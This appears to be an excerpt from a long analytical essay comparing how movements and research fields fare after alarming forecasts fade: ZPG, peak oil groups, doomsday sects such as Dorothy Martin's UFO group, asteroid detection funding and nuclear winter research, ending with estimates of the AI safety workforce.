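Money is part of the explanation. In 1998 ZPG listed 34 paid staff, including managers for direct mail, foundation grants and major gifts. InfluenceWatch puts its 2018 revenue at $12.0 million. If 30,000 members each paid the current $25 subscription, they would provide $750,000, or about 6% of that revenue. Donations and bequests could therefore keep the organisation going through a large fall in membership, which makes the recent membership figure a poor measure of its strength. The 1998 membership figure has a different weakness, because ZPG was then offering free membership to students who sent politicians four messages a year.

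Having paid staff does not guarantee that an organisation will last. ASPO-USA had a director and an office in Washington but faded because it lacked the money to keep them. Small peace groups with some paid staff also closed more often than those run by volunteers. Staff help an organisation last when someone other than its most alarmed supporters will pay them, as the government did when ZPG began its schools programme.

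ZPG also benefited because, after American fertility fell, it could still point to a world population that grew every year. Peak oil campaigners could not say the shortage had moved to another country, because oil trades in a world market. They could only predict a later shortage or turn to climate change, where larger organisations were already at work. ZPG could also claim some credit for smaller American families, while the peak oil movement had no comparable success to show donors.

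The contrast arises partly from comparing a whole movement, peak oil, with a single organisation within a movement, Zero Population Growth (ZPG). It is smaller when organisations are compared, because the Post Carbon Institute also survived the loss of its original subject. Public excitement about population also faded, much as it did about peak oil. ZPG's chapters fell from more than 100 to 18 by 1998, even as its reported membership rose.

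Organisations within the peak oil movement are easier to compare because they faced the same threat at the same time. Greer had heard that wealthy donors funded the Post Carbon Institute, and as far as he knew ASPO-USA had no such support. The institute lasted and ASPO-USA did not. But the institute also broadened its agenda, possibly because its donors preferred that, so we can't tell from these two cases whether money or breadth mattered more. ZPG also had money and a broad agenda, and it could point to the same threat elsewhere. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare many organisations, including some with money and a narrow agenda and some with a broad agenda and no money. The sample would also have to include population groups that closed in the 1970s and have no anniversary magazine documenting their history.

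ZPG's survival is weak evidence of whether its early staff stayed. Starkey reports that only four of the programme staff in 2017 had worked there before the name changed in 2002. A few people had much longer careers there. Pamela Wasserman joined straight from college in 1988 and was still running the education programme in 2025, and John Seager, a division director in 1998, had become president. Both joined long after the forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s had failed, so they could not have joined because of that particular fear.

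University researchers also kept studying population after the alarm had passed. The University of Michigan's Population Studies Center opened in 1961, when many people feared that population growth would overwhelm the world's resources. It was still open fifty years later, though the field's urgent questions had changed starkly, according to the university's Institute for Social Research. Demographers could apply the same methods to ageing or migration, an advantage that specialists in forecasting the date of peak oil did not have.

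## Groups whose predicted date passed

Few peak oil campaigners named a day for the collapse they expected, so they could keep saying that it was late. Some religious groups have predicted disaster to the day, and even the minute, so their members knew by the next morning that nothing had happened. Such groups are the source of the idea that people who have given up a lot for a prediction will believe it more strongly once it fails, though the case that made this idea famous is poor evidence for it. If the idea is right, a missed date could leave a movement more committed than before.

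### The flood predicted for 21 December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets guided her hand to write messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter learned of her from a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

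*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes a group that made little effort to recruit until the flying saucers it expected failed to arrive. Early on 21 December 1954, the group's leader, Dorothy Martin, announced that she had received a new message that God had called off the predicted flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away then contacted the press themselves.

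The psychologists attributed the change to what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with something else one knows. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy can relieve the discomfort by giving up the prophecy, but then he must accept that he lost the job for nothing. He can also keep believing and seek reassurance by winning converts, since each one makes the prophecy seem more likely to be true.

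The psychologists expected this only under five conditions, which *A man with a conviction is a hard man to change* (2016) reproduces from the book's opening pages. The first two make the belief hard to give up, because the person must hold it deeply and act on it, and must have taken an important step for it that is hard to undo. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believer must recognise that such events have occurred, which makes the belief hard to keep. The outcome then depends on the fifth condition, support from fellow believers. The psychologists thought that an isolated believer would probably give in, while a member of a convinced group would hold on and try to persuade outsiders.

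### What the observers' notes show

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with 1950s UFO magazines and Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of the observers' notes. He concludes that the group recruited actively before the predicted date and fell apart soon after.

Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian did much of the earlier recruiting. A magazine called *Roundhouse* printed Charles's first announcement in September 1954 and a sequel in October, although the psychologists wrote that apparently none of the fifty or more editors and publishers who received the announcement had printed it. Lillian posted copies of Martin's messages to flying saucer clubs. Martin quarrelled with the local police over her work with high school pupils and told the observers that her job until the disaster was to gather followers.

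The psychologists also treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a man came to the house to sell cemetery plots, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December an Air Force sergeant heard a similar explanation for about an hour and a half. The book presents the first visit as an oddity from a quiet period and the second as vigorous recruiting, although the predicted flood was still three days away. The psychologists could count the second visit as recruiting after a failed prediction because the saucers had already failed to arrive once when expected.

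The notes also show that the researchers influenced the group at its most important moment. Martin had decided that Riecken held a high spiritual rank, and members called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to appear, Martin offered a first explanation. Riecken mocked it and walked out of the house. Charles Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything for the cause and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken took this as confirmation of Festinger's theory, although his own request had prompted the reply. Riecken then went back inside and declared his faith restored. Martin cheered up at once and began writing the message about the cancelled flood.

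Other observers strengthened members' beliefs too. One of them, Elizabeth Williams, claimed to have dreamed that a shining man saved her from a flood, and Martin took the story as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams also faked messages from space for a member she disliked. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

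The burst of publicity was brief. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and found members waiting for a sign. Within weeks the group had scattered. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later took the name Sister Thedra and attracted new followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. According to Kelly, none of the volumes contains a defense of the prophecy or of the message that explained its failure.

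This evidence is strong on the early recruiting and the researchers' interference, but weaker on what members privately believed in January 1955. Martin left the Chicago area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and a court took custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter. The psychologists blamed such troubles for the group's collapse, and these troubles could have broken up a group of firm believers. Charles Laughead later suggested that perhaps the members' spirits had been lifted, which reinterprets the prophecy more than it admits an error. He, Lillian and Martin later studied alien messages together in Latin America. They seem to have dropped the date but kept the beliefs about aliens that had made it plausible, most of which were older than the group.

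### What remains of the theory

The historian Aaron Gulyas, who studies UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow. He thought Kelly could have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief despite the failed prediction. He accepted that the original study had ethical problems but thought its flaws undermined the concept of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly seemed to think.

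Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026), psychologists who work on the theory, make a similar defence in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*. They point out that thousands of experiments have tested the theory since 1956, so it does not depend on Martin's group. In one, from 1975, Christians read an article reporting evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article later expressed a stronger belief in his divinity. Other results have not fit the theory. In 2024, researchers at many laboratories asked students to write essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions moved towards the essays. The theory predicts a larger change among those who felt free to refuse, but they changed no more than the others. The Harmon-Joneses reply that even the students in the low-choice group felt fairly free.

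The Harmon-Joneses also say the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify, or that the effect would last forever. On that reading, the collapse of Martin's group doesn't refute the theory, but the theory becomes less useful for predicting whether people stay in a movement. An experiment that measures belief minutes after a shock can't show whether a person will still be working for the cause two years later, so studies of other groups are more informative on that question.

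### Two groups that went into shelters

In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt to repeat the study. They studied a Christian group, given the pseudonym Church of the True Word, that expected a nuclear attack. *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that 135 believers entered fallout shelters and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. The believers said that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn an indifferent world. They still thought war was imminent but did not try to recruit, although they had many opportunities.

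Kelly cites this study as one that found neither lasting conviction nor recruiting. According to Balch and colleagues, he is right about recruiting, but the members' conviction did last. The group therefore supports only the part of the 1956 claim about conviction, at least for the period covered by the follow-up interviews.

Balch and colleagues studied a second group, a small sect that had split from the Baha'i faith and was led by Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana. Jensen announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of humanity within an hour. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen, and many ran up large debts to build and stock shelters. Unlike Festinger's team, the researchers had the leader's permission to attend, and they waited in three of the shelters.

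The sect met all five of the 1956 conditions, but its members did not react as predicted. In the community shelter, people said little when the predicted minute passed, and some slipped out. That evening a large group went to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen set a new date, 7 May, which also passed. Conviction and recruiting fell. Some members took several months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them, so a researcher who interviewed them only in the first week might have mistaken their silence for confidence.

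### Twenty predictions in fifteen years

The researchers continued to study the sect. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) counted twenty specific predictions between 1979 and 1995. Jensen made the first two, and his deputy, Neal Chase, made the rest. The groups in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded after 1980, though new ones formed in Minnesota and Wisconsin. By 1994 the sect had 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere, probably little more than half the number who had planned to shelter in 1980.

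The leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected. After each failure they issued press releases, gave interviews and urged members to recruit. They said a prediction had come true spiritually, that another event had fulfilled it, or that they had miscalculated. When Halley's comet did not hit the earth in 1986, Jensen said a "spiritual stone" had hit it instead. Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record" after several failed predictions that a bomb would destroy New York.

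Ordinary members had learned to attach disclaimers to the predictions years before the leaders began doing so in 1993. They stayed loyal to Jensen and the faith, but everyday concerns gradually displaced preparation for the war. By 1986 even Jensen had dismantled his shelter. The sect's press releases, however, still made it seem as alarmed as ever.

The sect's survival is therefore weak evidence that people continued to act on the forecast. Members who no longer built shelters had much less to lose when the next prediction failed, which may help explain how the group survived so many failures. Its leaders also helped it survive by predicting smaller disasters, such as the destruction of one city, as steps towards the final war.

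### Do most groups survive?

Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that a prediction is only one of the things holding a group together, along with a broad set of beliefs, rituals and friendships. When the date passes, members usually decide that the predicted event did happen, but on a spiritual level that nobody can check.

One of his examples is Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who announced in 1814, aged 64, that she would bear a holy child. She showed signs of pregnancy, and several doctors said she was pregnant. Then the signs disappeared, and she died within weeks. A follower, George Turner, said the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of her followers stayed. But Turner also predicted that the child would return in 1820, and he lost his credibility when it didn't. His successor set no date.

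Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, reviewed the published cases and reached the opposite conclusion from Melton's. He argues that survivorship bias distorts the literature, and that even among the groups scholars have studied, the most common outcome was that the group ended. He also re-examined the groups cited as survivors. Of five that Melton used, two broke up immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Lorne Dawson's influential 1999 review counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although Dawson's own source acknowledged that it no longer existed. Both Melton and Dawson also counted Martin's group as a survivor.

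The disagreement is partly about whether survival means that the movement continues or that its original members stay. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return in 1844, and Melton notes that the movement has several million adherents today. Almost all of them joined later or descend from later converts, so the figure does not show how many of Miller's own followers stayed.

The Jehovah's Witnesses also survived several failed dates. Many had expected the present world to end in 1975, and according to Kelly, Richard Singelenberg's 1989 study of Dutch Witnesses found that the failure harmed recruiting. In 1970, Joseph Zygmunt had found the same effect after the Witnesses' earlier dates. A large organisation can survive a few years of poor recruiting that would end a small one.

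Kelly also finds that groups fared better when they based their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they relied on a leader's private revelations. This is probably because, after a failed interpretation of the Bible, believers can still trust the Bible and someone else can offer a new reading. A failed message from Martin's aliens, however, cast doubt on the only person who could hear them.

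### Selective exit

A group can become more convinced on average even when none of its members does. In a 2007 essay, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Eliezer Yudkowsky offered this as an alternative to cognitive dissonance. Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of those that remain. Yudkowsky suggested that doubters similarly leave a group first after a shock. This selective exit can make a failed prophecy appear to have strengthened belief.

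Suppose five members rate their confidence in a prophecy at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 out of 100, an average of 60. The date passes and each member's confidence drops by ten points. The two least convinced, now at 10 and 30, leave. The remaining three are at 50, 70 and 90, so the group's average has risen to 70 even though each of them is less sure than before.

Yudkowsky proposed a second effect, in which discussions settle around a more extreme position because the doubters who restrained the others have left. The member at 50, who used to be average, is now the group's sceptic and may drift upwards to fit in. The first effect follows arithmetically if doubters tend to leave early, but the second requires the remaining members to change their minds.

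The essay relied on *When Prophecy Fails*, so Kelly's findings weaken it, some parts more than others. The 1956 book describes doubters leaving before the last deadline, including a new follower who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never returned. Kelly does not dispute these departures and cites them as evidence against the psychologists' own thesis. But he found no group of more extreme believers left behind. In January 1955 a young follower told an observer that the younger people felt let down, and most of the people who should have become more extreme under Yudkowsky's theory had dispersed.

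Evidence from the other groups is mixed. In the True Word shelters, 32 of 135 people left before the 42 days were over, and the group's belief stayed firm. That fits selective exit if the least convinced left early, but the published figures don't show whether they did. In Montana, the members who remained became less preoccupied with the war, and several important or high-ranking members left in 1991, 1994 and 1996. The American peace groups whose average opposition to all wars rose after the Cold War fit selective exit better, though the surveys did not follow individuals.

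Selective exit could therefore still plausibly make averages misleading, but there is little direct evidence that those who stay become more extreme. A proper test would record each member's belief before the predicted date and interview everyone afterwards, including those who had left.

### What a missed date would mean for researchers

A researcher who forecasts AI usually gives a probability for each of many years. A single year without the predicted event should lower confidence in such a forecast but cannot refute it. Confidence should fall further if the forecaster had put more probability on an early arrival.

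Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a fast view or a slow view of AI progress is right. On the slow view, there was a 5% chance that superhuman AI would arrive by a certain date. The date passes without it. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the fast view is right becomes

0.5 × (1 − f) ÷ [0.5 × (1 − f) + 0.5 × 0.95],

where f is the chance that the fast view had given to arrival by the date.

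| Chance of arrival by the date on the fast view | Chance that the fast view is right after the miss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 95% | 5% |

The believers in Missoula were close to the last row. Someone who had put only 20% on the date has little to explain and could reasonably carry on working. The same flexibility can become an excuse if a forecaster moves the range back every year, as Chase did with the bombings he predicted. But when a researcher publishes probabilities in advance, other people can check them. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true only a third of the time is overconfident, whatever the explanation for each miss.

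After the deadline, Jensen's followers were scattered across several shelters and states, and for days they lacked information about what the failure meant. AI researchers have no prophet, and they can run experiments, read one another's results and disagree about dates without leaving the field. Kelly's finding about shared authority suggests that this should help a field survive a bad forecast, though all his evidence comes from religious groups. Researchers also have salaries and careers, so if the belief term, B, fell, they would have more reasons to stay than Martin's followers had.

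The social effects of a predicted date may carry over better to AI safety. A forecaster may give a twenty-year range with 2030 as the most likely year, but headlines tend to report only 2030. A student might then abandon a doctorate to work on the problem while there is time, and a donor might spend ten years' worth of money in three. These decisions are as hard to undo as building a fallout shelter, even if the forecast was careful. When 2030 passes, the forecaster can say that the range included later years, but the student still has no doctorate and the donor has less money to give.

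Preparing for a predicted date can also reduce recruiting before anyone knows whether the forecast is right. In the last two months before 29 April 1980, Jensen's followers taught the faith less because they were busy building shelters and printing his book. A research organisation that expected only two years of useful work would likewise have little reason to take on a student who needed five years of training. If the date then passed without a catastrophe, the organisation would be short of trained people just as outsiders were becoming harder to recruit.

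## Asteroid and nuclear winter research after the estimates fell

Astronomers who search for dangerous asteroids have cut the estimated death toll from impacts by roughly nine tenths. NASA now spends about fifty times as much on the work as it did in the early 2000s, before adjusting for inflation. Climate scientists also lowered their first estimates of "nuclear winter", the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war, but by 1994 they had almost stopped publishing on the subject. Both groups were paid professionals, unlike most of the volunteers and believers in the earlier cases, and their own results helped to lower the alarm.

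### How finding an asteroid lowers the risk

A near-Earth asteroid is one whose orbit brings it close to the Earth's. Once astronomers have measured its position several times, they can calculate its orbit and project it forward for about a century. Nearly every asteroid they find is on course to miss. Astronomers can then leave it out of their estimate of the danger, though finding it made nobody safer because it was never going to hit.

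Scientific American's *Threatening Asteroids* estimates that asteroids a kilometre or more across, which could devastate the whole planet, hit Earth about once every half a million years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Suppose there are 1,000 such asteroids, all equally likely to hit, and astronomers find 900 and calculate that all of them will miss. The other 100 carry a tenth of the original risk, so the chance for the century falls to about 1 in 50,000. If one of the 900 had been on course to hit, the estimate would have risen almost to certainty, perhaps with decades left to deflect the asteroid.

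The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can rise before it falls. In January 2025 astronomers found a small chance that 2024 YR4, a newly discovered asteroid 40 to 90 metres across, would hit in December 2032. According to The Space Review, such odds usually drop to zero within days, but these climbed above 1%. Early measurements leave a wide range of places where the asteroid could be on the day. If that range is 100 Earths wide and includes the Earth, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better measurements narrow the range to 40 Earths and it still includes the Earth, the chance rises to 2.5%. Further measurements usually show that the asteroid will miss, as they did for 2024 YR4.

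### From 1,300 expected deaths a year to 91

Congress ordered a study of the danger from asteroids in 1990, a year after one passed close to the Earth, according to *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* by The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter of the resulting report, put the chance of an impact large enough to ruin harvests worldwide at very roughly 1 in 10,000 in a lifetime. In 1998 Congress required NASA to find 90% of the kilometre-size asteroids near the Earth, according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*.

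Astronomers had passed that goal by September 2011, when NASA announced the results of a survey lasting several years. They had found 93% of the asteroids, a figure that Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* describes as likely to be robust. There were also fewer large asteroids than astronomers had thought. Tim Spahr, who directed the centre that collects asteroid observations, said that the risk of a really large asteroid striking without warning had been "substantially reduced" (The Register, 2011).

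Researchers express the remaining danger from asteroids as an average number of deaths a year. In almost every year the true number is zero, but once in hundreds of thousands of years it could be in the billions. A 2003 NASA report put the average at about 1,300 deaths a year if astronomers had found nothing, and projected that it would be 88% lower, roughly 150, by 2008. Chapman (2004) gave the same figure for when the survey reached its goal. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) used a lower figure, 91 deaths a year.

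Estimates from different sources are less consistent. Scientific American put the average at 1,000 deaths a year when astronomers had found about three quarters of the large asteroids. If the missing quarter accounted for nearly all of those deaths, the figure before any search would have been close to 4,000, three times NASA's. The estimates depend heavily on how large an asteroid must be to cause a worldwide catastrophe, and nobody has been able to observe that threshold. According to a dissenting passage in the 2010 report, the figure of 91 was based on a threshold well below the best estimate at the time, three kilometres. The size of the fall is therefore better established than the number of expected deaths before or after it.

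The astronomers also corrected errors that had exaggerated the danger. One of them, Harris, found that rounding had distorted his published estimates. The correction cut the estimated number of dangerous asteroids still to be found from 100 to fewer than 40, according to Behind the Black's *Astronomers reduce estimate of still undiscovered dangerous asteroids*.

### A larger budget for a smaller risk

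NASA achieved most of this reduction on about $4 million a year. The large increases came afterwards, as the figures in Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, show:

| Budget year | All planetary defence | Finding and tracking asteroids |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | $20.4 million |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | $40.5 million |
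| 2017 | $60 million | $43.9 million |
| 2019 | $157 million | $59 million |

The total budget grew 42-fold in ten years, while the part for searching grew 16-fold. Most of the difference paid for DART, a spacecraft that later struck an asteroid and changed its orbit. The budget is therefore a poor measure of how many people worked in the field. NASA's inspector general reported that in 2014, when the budget had already grown tenfold, only one full-time employee oversaw the agency's search programme.

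The field had more to do partly because Congress set a second goal before NASA had met the first. A 2005 law required NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, which is large enough to devastate a region. The new goal also followed from the success of the old one. Chapman had calculated that once astronomers had found most of the kilometre-size asteroids, nearly half of the remaining danger would come from bodies 70 to 600 metres across.

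But the law provided no money, and for five years NASA's search budget stayed below $4 million, less than the travel budget of its headquarters staff. Dreier, who heads space policy at The Planetary Society, points out that the arguments for searching were the same in 2010 as in 2005, and he attributes the increases that followed to politics. In 2010 the White House gave up a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and proposed sending them to an asteroid, so NASA would need to find more asteroids. The same budget request included a fivefold increase in search money. A second large increase, in the 2014 budget, accompanied a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. Then members of Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it, probably because it would be managed by a Maryland laboratory that was short of planetary missions.

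Dreier relies mainly on the timing and wording of NASA's budget requests, which show how NASA justified the money better than they show why Congress agreed. In 2011, for example, NASA asked for $20.8 million and spent $7.8 million. A National Research Council report had also made the scientific case for more funding in early 2010, so astronauts may not deserve all the credit. Dreier is more convincing that the asteroid explosion over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 did not cause the growth, because the White House had already settled its request to double the search budget.

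### An unfinished search

By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40% of the hazardous asteroids at least 140 metres across, and NASA missed its 2020 deadline for finding 90%. It is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to speed up the search. Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* reports that the mission's leader, Amy Mainzer, told a congressional hearing that the telescope should reach the 90% goal within 10 to 12 years.

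More discoveries will also create more work. According to NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), NEO Surveyor and the Rubin Observatory, a new telescope in Chile, should find far more asteroids than existing instruments can. Other astronomers will have to observe each one again to pin down its orbit. In April 2029 the asteroid Apophis, which is larger than the Empire State Building, will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth, giving researchers a rare chance to study an asteroid closely.

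The field's funding is still insecure. In 2022 NASA proposed delaying NEO Surveyor by two years and cut its planned 2023 budget from $174.2 million to $39.9 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* puts the whole programme at $200 million a year but calls that funding "tenuous". NASA's 2026 budget request proposed ending a mission that could have visited Apophis. So the field can cite an unmet legal target when it asks for money each year, but it still depends on Congress to provide it.

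### Two estimates of nuclear winter

Nuclear winter theory describes a chain of events, so researchers could not lower the estimated risk by counting, as asteroid researchers could. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires produce soot. Some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and blocks sunlight, perhaps for years, which cools the land below.

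Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first full calculation of nuclear winter in December 1983. Their main scenario was a war between the United States and the Soviet Union with an explosive power of 5 billion tons of TNT. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that the calculation gave land temperatures of about −20°C a month after the war and below-average temperatures for 300 days. The calculation also found that even a war with a fiftieth of that explosive power could cool the surface by 20 to 40°C if it set enough cities on fire.

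Critics attacked the model more than the basic idea. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists the main objections. The model averaged conditions over the whole globe and treated the planet as either all land or all ocean, so it left out the heat oceans would carry to land. It ignored the seasons, although a war in July would harm northern crops more than one in January. It also left out the rain clouds that large fires can create, which might wash out some of the smoke early.

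*Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) gave a milder estimate. As the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022) summarises it, a war was unlikely to bring an apocalyptic winter and more likely to bring a ruinous "nuclear fall". The danger was smaller but still enormous, because crops can fail at temperatures well above freezing. A reader who remembered only that the estimate had fallen could easily have missed how much danger remained.

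### Research shrank before the Cold War ended

Nuclear winter research at first had more money than the asteroid search had two decades later. Three American agencies spent $3.5 million on it in the 1985 budget year and planned to spend $5.5 million in 1986, taking the money from their existing budgets. The committee that planned the programme had considered up to $50 million in new money over five years. The agencies said they meant to continue until 1990 but didn't say how much they would spend. Scientists warned GAO that the programme might lose valuable expertise, because researchers choose projects partly by the funding they expect later.

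Scouras and colleagues reviewed the scientific studies of nuclear winter and a selection of policy papers. In the eight years after the 1983 calculation, more than 25 researchers in four countries produced eleven comprehensive studies. Publications peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987 and had essentially stopped by 1994. The review leaves out papers on a single step, such as how smoke rises, so some related research probably continued uncounted.

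The review's main explanation is the end of the Cold War, which made a large nuclear war seem very unlikely. It adds that the proposed remedies, such as near-total disarmament, were impractical, and that the science remained uncertain and had been politicized from the start. The 1983 team had announced its results with the open aim of promoting arms control, and Sagan campaigned for deep cuts in nuclear weapons, so officials who disliked his proposals could dismiss the science too.

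But the end of the Cold War cannot explain the whole decline, because most of the fall in publications had happened by 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall came down. The milder estimates may have made the subject less urgent, or researchers may have answered the questions that their models could handle. Governments had also resumed arms talks in 1985, which Meyer blames for the peace movement's decline in the same years. The collapse of the Soviet Union better explains why the remaining work stopped and why nobody restarted it for more than a decade.

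Studies in the early 1990s still predicted that a large nuclear war would cool the land by 10 to 20°C on average. The estimated severity had fallen from its peak, and the perceived chance of a war had fallen much further. Since the overall risk depends on both, a government could reasonably spend less on it, but researchers had not ruled out the catastrophe the way astronomers rule out an asteroid impact.

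### Where the researchers came from

*A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), Badash's history of the field's rise and fall, traces how studies of volcanic eruptions, ozone loss and the death of the dinosaurs merged into a new specialty. Turco had modelled the haze that an asteroid impact might have created 65 million years ago. Pollack and Toon had studied a dust storm that cooled Mars. Paul Crutzen, whose 1982 paper with John Birks first drew attention to the smoke from a nuclear war, had worked on the ozone layer and sampled smoke from burning forests in Brazil. They studied particles in the air, and nuclear war was one application of that research.

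Most of them could therefore leave nuclear winter without changing profession. Sagan regarded his move into the subject as temporary from the start. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts that, at a meeting to plan the Galileo space probe in the early 1980s, he told colleagues he would do little on the probe "for the next year or so". In the earlier inequality (B + T + P > A), the alternative, A, was attractive and readily available, while short-term grants offered little pay or security, P. A researcher who was still just as worried about nuclear war could go back to studying volcanoes when the grant ran out.

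### The revival from 2007

In 2007 Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock, who had published on nuclear winter in 1984, returned to the subject with several colleagues. They modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found an average global cooling of 1.25°C that lasted for years and a 10% fall in rain and snow. The predicted cooling was far smaller than in 1983, but the war was also much smaller and seemed more plausible. When the group modelled a large war with modern computers, it found 7 to 8°C of cooling that lasted for years, which was less cooling than the 1983 estimates but over a longer period.

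The revival began without new official alarm. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a community that grew steadily over the next decade and drew little attention in Washington. The first papers used National Science Foundation grants that were not specifically for nuclear winter. Later money came from a Swiss government task force, a Swedish doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Researchers who already had posts and computer models in climate science needed fairly little money to start again.

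The American laboratories that design nuclear weapons later rejoined the debate. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos studied the same war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. Less soot reached the stratosphere in their model, mainly because they assumed less fuel and no firestorm. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the modelled fire was not typical of an attack on a crowded city. Ross argues that scientists' conclusions have tended to follow their employers' interests, with the weapons laboratories playing down the danger and universities stressing it. But a 2020 study from Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found a larger effect on the climate than Los Alamos had, though a shorter one than Robock's colleagues predicted.

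Congress asked for an independent review in 2021, and the agency that runs the weapons laboratories paid for it. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), sets out four scenarios for future studies, from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how much cooling each scenario would cause. It found large uncertainties at every step, including what would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and recommended that government agencies support projects to compare models. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

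### Why one field grew and the other almost stopped

Asteroid astronomers can estimate how much of their task remains. If they have found 40% of the asteroids in a size range and the goal is 90%, the purpose of another telescope is clear. Nuclear winter researchers have no comparable measure of progress. Nobody can safely test the whole chain of events from nuclear war to global cooling, and the uncertainties accumulate at each step. An official who had funded ten studies could not tell how much of the question an eleventh would settle.

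Congress ordered the Defense Department to report on nuclear winter in 1985 and again in 1986, and the department could meet each order by delivering a document. The asteroid law set NASA a goal it has still not met, so the law's supporters can cite it every year. The law was not enough by itself, and funding was low for five years after 2005. It seems to have mattered mainly once NASA had other political reasons to ask for money.

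Politics affected both fields, but the asteroid search depended less on a single set of events. It gained support first from plans for astronauts and then from a laboratory's need for work, and asteroids remained a hazard regardless of relations between governments. Nuclear winter became prominent during the Cold War. Martin (1988) argues in *Nuclear winter* that funding and prevailing social ideas helped make it a research priority. When the Cold War ended, the field had no other group ready to fund it.

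Having other work to return to made nuclear winter easy to abandon, but it also kept people employed in nearby subjects, with skills they could use when they came back. Toon co-wrote both the 1983 and 2007 papers, and in 2025 he and Robock published a book that again linked nuclear winter to the death of the dinosaurs. We can't infer much about the rest from two well-known researchers, however. Scouras and colleagues count more than 25 researchers in the first period but don't report how many ever worked on the subject again.

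## The AI safety workforce: size, motives, pay and exits

AI safety employs far more people than nuclear winter research ever did, but nobody knows exactly how many. The most detailed public count dates from September 2025. A writer on the effective altruism movement's online forum estimated that about 600 people did technical work on AI safety and about 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. These are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The same writer's estimate for 2022 was about 400, of whom 300 were technical. In 2023, 80,000 Hours also put the total at about 400, but with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, according to *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?*

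To make the 2025 list, the writer found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their staff pages and publications, and guessed how many people at each worked full-time on safety. The list included 70 technical organisations and 45 others. Readers soon found mistakes. One research group appeared twice. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, while the list gave 10. An employee of a Cambridge research centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for it worked on the relevant risks.

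The list also leaves out people who work on safety at places that don't call themselves safety organisations. For example, a university researcher who splits her time between testing language models and making them safer would probably not appear. The list also has limited coverage of Chinese institutes.

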